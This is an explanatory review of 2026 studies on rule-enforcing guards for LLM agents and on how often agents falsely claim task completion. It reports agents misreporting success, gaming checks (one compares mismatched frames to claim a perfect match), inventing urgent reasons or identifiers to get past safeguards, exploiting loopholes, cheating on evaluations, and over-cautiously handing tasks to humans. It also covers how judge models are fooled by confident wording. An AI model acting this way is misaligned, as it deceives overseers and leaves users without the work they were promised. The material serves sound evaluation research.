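A guard that blocks bad calls, like a list of prohibitions, rules out bad runs but doesn't make the agent choose a good one. On Toolathlon with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent guarded by Soteria obeyed every rule in all 43 tasks and completed 8. Without a guard, the agent completed 13 tasks but broke a rule in 8 of those. A company that cares only about the final state would prefer the unguarded agent.

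Many of the Toolathlon rules are conditional duties, such as reading a file back after writing it, so an agent that writes nothing can't break them. The violation count alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent completes its tasks. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the number of files written fell from 281 without a guard to 62 with Soteria, but the share of finished tasks rose slightly, from 14.0% to 16.3%.

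*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a more extreme case in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents that couldn't get past an identity check made up user identifiers or found another unsafe route. The result comes from a single study of customer-service tasks and may not apply to other kinds of tasks.

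It helps to tell a blocked agent what it can do instead. In one of MENTOR's test tasks, a user asks for a business-class seat that the manual forbids. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and 5 runs ended with no flight. MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. Dantas and colleagues report a similar effect for Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

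Agents can also fail by being too careful. In the retail tasks, unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 made the needed change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. It handed 23 tasks to a human, including one in which it had already identified the customer, the order and the product. Soteria's plan specified the next call, and with that plan the agent made a change in every task that required one.

### How often the translation is wrong

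A formula can be well formed and still describe the wrong task. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which language models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for planning software. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. A program that checks only syntax would therefore have passed nearly all of GPT-4o's wrong translations. The best specially trained model described the right problem 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

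CaMeLoT's results show a smaller gap of the same kind. Every obligation that Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed was well formed, but the model identified exactly the right set of required actions in only 85 of the 97 tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues accept 3 more in which it correctly made an action conditional, which leaves 9 tasks with the wrong requirements. The comparison covers only which state-changing tools the agent must call, so it wouldn't detect a wrong amount or recipient.

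Soteria relies on people to catch such mistakes. A language model drafts the formulas, and the researchers then go through the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing their results, He and colleagues still had to correct wrong formulas and add missing ones, so the formulas behind the zero violations were not all fixed in advance.

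MENTOR uses one model to check another. A translator model writes the formulas, and an evaluator model writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares the labels with the results of evaluating the formulas on the same runs, and the two models revise their work until the labels and results match or they run out of rounds. A match is some evidence that the formulas are right, but both models may have misread a sentence in the same way.

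The choice of translator greatly affects how often an agent succeeds. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the formulas, an agent based on the small open model Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of the operations tasks. With formulas by Claude Sonnet, the same agent did so on 34%.

The request must also be translated at the start of every run. MENTOR uses a language model to extract details such as the route and whether the trip is urgent. In another group of tasks, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 extracted the details, but on only 2% when Llama 3.1 did. The agent did much better without MENTOR than with Llama 3.1 as the extractor, succeeding in all five runs on 33% of tasks.

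### Too weak, too strong, or aimed at the wrong thing

A completion condition is too weak if an agent can meet it with bad work. In one of Soteria's airline tasks, a user wants to cancel two reservations. Unguarded GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether the passenger had flown. The benchmark gave the run full credit because the cancellations matched the expected outcome.

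Soteria would have required the missing check, but its cancellation formulas leave the other loophole open. They accept any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class, so an agent could upgrade the ticket, look it up again, check for flown flights and cancel without violating either formula. The rule has to refer to the cabin class at the start of the run, just as the postcondition for an addition program has to refer to the starting values.

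Anand and colleagues found a weak completion condition in SOP-Bench, a benchmark of workplace procedures. To register a patient, the agent should look up details such as insurance status and pass them to a registration tool. The benchmark's version of that tool ignores its inputs and returns the stored correct answer, and the scorer checks only outputs. In 68% of the unguarded Qwen3 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, the agent had passed the tool details that didn't match its lookups.

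A condition that is too strong rejects good work. DynaGuard, a guard that uses a language model as judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in one airline task, including harmless lookups. It required the agent to get the user's confirmation first, though the manual required this only for certain actions. The duty ◇filed is also too strong if one of the invoices is damaged, because the agent can then never finish properly. MENTOR's language can express an exception, as in ◇(filed ∨ reported), but someone has to think to include it.

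Software benchmarks have the same problem. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, agents must fix faults in real programs, and a set of tests serves as the postcondition. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and found tests that rejected correct work or were broken in other ways. A test can reject a correct repair by requiring a function name that the task description never mentions. An agent can then pass only by guessing the name or already knowing the official solution.

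A condition can also test for something that merely accompanies the goal. In the travel example, the booking tool rejects a business-class request with a message that an urgent reason is required, and unguarded agents often invented one. The company wants to know whether the traveller has an urgent reason, but the tool only tests whether the agent has stated one. MENTOR checks for the reason in the user's original request, which the agent can't change.

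CaMeLoT's own worked example has a subtler fault. The user asks the agent to check recent transactions and to change a password if anything looks suspicious. The resulting formula requires that, after the check, changing the password is still possible:

AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions → EF(call_update_password))

AG means "at every point on every path". CaMeLoT's model of the plan keeps the branches but drops the conditions that decide between them. Therefore, a plan that changes the password only when nothing looks suspicious also satisfies the formula.

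Faulty conditions also distort measurements of what agents can do. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated in some runs, and cheating can meet the scorer's condition without completing the task. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending only on how METR counted the cheating, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust.

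## How often language-model agents claim completion wrongly

If an agent reports that it has archived three invoices but the archive holds only two, the report is a *false success*, whether the agent misread the inbox or made the report up. A crash or a refusal prompts someone to check, but a false success may go unnoticed until a supplier asks for payment.

Researchers measured false success in several settings in 2026. The main rates they reported range from 15% to 82%, partly because they divided the number of false successes by different totals.

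### Three rates

One can divide the number of false successes by the number of failed runs, success claims, or total runs. Suppose three agents each attempt the invoice task 1,000 times.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task and claimed success | 600 | 780 | 980 |
| Failed and admitted it | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Failed and claimed success | 200 | 200 | 18 |
| Claims among failures | 50% | 91% | 90% |
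| Failures among claims | 25% | 20% | 1.8% |
| False claims among all runs | 20% | 20% | 1.8% |

Agent B is an improved version of agent A that completes 180 of the tasks that A gave up on and admitted failing. B makes as many false claims of success as A, but it reports a far larger share of its failures as successes because it fails less often. B and agent C have the same rate by this measure, but a success report from B is 11 times as likely to be false as one from C.

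False completion claims can be counted as a share of failed tasks, of completion claims, or of all tasks. The share of failed tasks measures how often an agent that has failed claims success. A manager who reads "all invoices filed" needs the share of completion claims, which measures how often such reports are wrong. The share of all tasks shows how many false reports to expect from a given amount of work.

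### Personal apps and customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed recorded runs from two benchmarks. In the first, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as those for email, shopping and payments. At the end, an agent can write "success" or "fail" to a database, and test programs check whether the apps are in the required state. Advani excluded runs that ended without a status, as well as two agent designs that always write "success". Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%).

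In the published counts, the two remaining designs wrote "success" in 2,014 of 3,510 runs. Of those claims, 71% were false, so 41% of all runs were false successes. Another 1,042 runs stopped without a status. If those also count as failures, the first rate falls from 75.8% to 49%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are too old for these figures to be much of a guide to current agents.

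The second benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. A run failed if its final state didn't match the required one, which happened 1,730 times. These agents don't report a status, so Advani labelled their closing messages by searching for phrases such as "has been" and "I cannot". A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

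By these labels, 616 of the failures (36%) were false successes, 753 were admitted failures, and the rest were unclear. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Because most runs succeeded, false successes made up only 6% of all runs.

### Robots, research software and the command line

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the strongest current agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated robot tasks. Tasks included the Tower of Hanoi and inserting a graphics card, and each agent used 13 interfaces to control the robot. Reaching the goal didn't end an episode, so the agent had to decide when it was done, and a scorer it couldn't see judged the physical outcome.

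Claude Code claimed completion in 96 of its 117 failed episodes (82.1%), and Codex in 78 of 110 (70.9%). Most of the agents' completion claims were true, but 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, also found that most success claims were correct. They tested nine combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software through which the model acts, on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. An agent ends its attempt by calling a function that records whether it believes it succeeded, and a hidden program checks the outcome. In 675 attempts, agents claimed success 247 times, and 173 of those claims were correct.

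Of the 491 failed attempts, 74 (15%) ended with the agent falsely claiming success. Another 345 ended with no claim, nearly always because the agent had reached a limit on tool calls or time. In the remaining 146 failures, where the agent claimed either success or failure, it falsely claimed success 51% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra in Codex claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures on CodeActionBench, compared with 78 of 110 on RUIBench. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The rate may be lower on CodeActionBench because it requires an explicit judgement of success or failure, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and robot controls.

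*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on installing the software behind a published research paper on a fresh computer. A hidden program then runs a small version of one of the paper's experiments and checks its output. Five models attempted 51 tasks each and failed 181 of the 255 runs. In 102 of the failures, the agent had decided to stop rather than hitting a limit. Of those 102 runs, 60 ended with a report marked SUCCESS and 32 with one marked PARTIAL.

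The stronger models were less likely to report failure. GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro stopped on their own in 32 failed runs and reported SUCCESS in all of them. GPT-5.4-Mini, which had the lowest success rate, stopped on its own in 42 failed runs and reported SUCCESS in 17.

The smallest of these studies, in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 45 failed tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work. The agent, the model Kimi K3 in a harness called openJuiwen, had attempted 63 tasks. It wrote a final report for 35 of the 45 failures, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every requirement.

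The table lists the rates, most of them calculated from the published counts. Entries marked "or more" are calculated as if every successful run ended in a success claim. If some didn't, the true rate is higher.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Claims among failures | Failures among claims | False claims among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 1,879 with a status | 76% | 71% | 41% |
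| tau2-bench, eight models | 1,730 | 36% | 7% or more | 6% |
| RUIBench, Claude Code | 117 | 82% | 26% | 25% |
| RUIBench, Codex | 110 | 71% | 22% | 20% |
| CodeActionBench, nine combinations | 491 | 15% | 30% | 11% |
| DeployBench, five models | 181 | 33% | 45% or more | 24% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi K3 | 45 | 78% | 66% or more | 56% |

Failed runs in CodeActionBench are the least likely to include a claim of completion, because they usually end before the agent can make one. However, agents fail more often in CodeActionBench than in RUIBench, so a larger share of their completion claims are false.

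### How agents come to a wrong claim

Many agents don't look again before claiming success. On 23 of the RUIBench tasks, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without another observation, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. In a test on a real robot, Claude Code wrote a program that placed three dominoes in a row, then declared the task complete without checking the spacing.

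Some agents claim success without doing the work. In AppWorld, the pattern most typical of these false claims is a series of calls that only read information, such as fetching a list of payments several times. Runs in which the agent admits failure more often contain repeated attempts to change something, such as placing an order two or three times.

More careful agents check their work before claiming completion, but their checks can miss what the task requires. In one DeployBench task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install the software for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It tested AdaLoRA's own library on a toy model and reported success when the test passed. The experiment in the AdaLoRA paper adapts a real language model and needs another software package, which the agent hadn't installed. In all 32 failures in which one of the three stronger models stopped on its own, the model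 had run a substantial check, but the check either covered the wrong target or was less demanding than the hidden program's.

An agent can also change a check until it passes. One Terminal-Bench task required the agent to design a small game console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. Kimi K3 didn't have the reference image, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the two outputs. It repaired the design, but a small mismatch remained. It then compared frame 40 of the design's output with frame 60 of the console model's output, got a difference of zero, and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. With a different harness, Kimi K3 removed the remaining defect and passed.

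In three of the 35 cases with a final report, the agent noticed a discrepancy and blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its own test. Each time, the grader's test for that item failed.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent false claims of success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, yet it had the highest false-success rate on tau2-bench. Advani found that in its false successes, this reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

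### Can another model tell?

A company could have a second model read the record of each run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict, which together give each run a score for how likely it is to have failed.

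The usual measure for such scores is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The false success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

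The best result on tau2-bench was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge with the agent's closing message removed. With the message included, it scored 0.58. It scored 0.63 when given the full task description and the expected actions, so missing information about the task wasn't the main problem.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident wording as evidence of completion. The most direct support comes from a small experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote the agent's closing admissions of failure as confident reports of success, leaving the agent's actions unchanged. The new wording alone changed the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 11 of 45 runs each.

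The best AUROC on AppWorld was only 0.54, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Advani compared false successes with admitted failures. Both kinds of run failed, so a judge that correctly called every run a failure, with equal confidence, would score exactly 0.5. A simple classifier trained on the agents' sequences of calls reached 0.95 on the same comparison, but that is also of little use to a company because the agent's reported status already separates the two groups.

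The tau2-bench results do compare false successes with real ones. A classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, well above the best judge. But the classifier depends on the vocabulary of the business, and it averaged only 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse.

Advani also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. These figures aren't comparable because the two tests had different rates of false success, about 7% of runs for the classifier and 45% for the judge, as implied by the published precision. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs.

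A newer judge did better when it was given the result instead of the conversation. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the final camera images that the robot agent had already received. It correctly identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model in a new session, so the model could detect most of the failures it had reported as successes.

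A detection rate alone can make a judge look better than it is, since a judge that rejected every run would detect every failure. These judges were also newer models than Advani's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the images.

### Checking the result itself

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested *postcondition checks*, which let an agent compare a tool's report with the actual state. The tools sometimes reported success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. Each agent faced the same task and fault twice, once with the check available and once without.

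Across 144 matched pairs, the check reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5). Wrong claims include false reports of both success and failure. The effect depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Reduction in wrong final claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

The check did not help GPT-5.6 Sol because it already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors. In a smaller test with 27 pairs, the tool had completed only part of the work but reported all of it as done. There the check reduced wrong claims by 51.9 percentage points, with an interval from 25.9 to 77.8.

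Wang injected the faults deliberately, so the experiment measures the effect of a check when a tool's report is false, not how often tools give false reports. The check also used an authoritative record of the state. An invoice agent gets the same benefit only if it can query the archive itself, not just a list of unread messages.

The scope of the check also matters. Bai and colleagues added checks to individual robot actions, so the agent learned whether each grasp or placement had worked. They ran 60 episodes in each condition.

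| | Failed episodes | False completion claims | Claims among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Report failed actions | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Report them and retry automatically | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

With automatic retries, the number of false claims rose from 14 to 15. The share of failures that the agent reported as successes fell by 12.5 percentage points, but only because the agent failed more often. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that checking single actions prevents false claims of success. Such checks can miss errors in the overall result, for example when a robot places every domino where it intended but the spacing is wrong.

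False successes may be rarer when someone other than the agent can check the result. In the telecom part of tau2-bench, where the simulated customer can see whether the service works, 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in the airline part and 47% in the shop part. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since the telecom figure rests on 15 false successes in one domain that differs from the others in many ways.

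### Loops that end when a judge is satisfied

A judge can also control when the agent stops. OpenHands, the open-source platform that ran the DeployBench agents, can keep an agent working until a second model finds evidence that the task is complete. The DeployBench agents decided for themselves when to stop, so their results don't measure how well this method works.

Such a loop ends when the judge rules the task complete, and because the judge can be wrong, each extra round can be another chance to stop too early. Some of the judge's errors come from the evidence the agent gives it, such as a confident closing message or the output of a faulty test, which can lead it to accept the same false result as the agent. In openJiuwen's simpler version of the loop, the harness prompts the agent to re-check every requirement before it finishes. It did so on 54 of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks,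 but among the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared closely, they found no case in which the prompt decided the outcome. On the game-console task, the agent took seven more turns to re-check its work with the same faulty comparison and again reported a perfect match.

A judge is therefore more likely to be right if it gets evidence that the agent didn't choose, such as a list of the archive's contents that the filing system produces directly. In DeployBench, the judge would have to run the paper's experiment instead of reading the agent's test results.

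An agent may be unable to repair its work even when a judge correctly rejects its claim of completion. When the robot agents automatically retried failed actions, only 2 of 32 corrections rescued a failed grasp. The loop therefore needs a resource limit and a way to report failure. Otherwise, if the agent can't fix the problem, the loop can end only when the judge wrongly accepts a claim.
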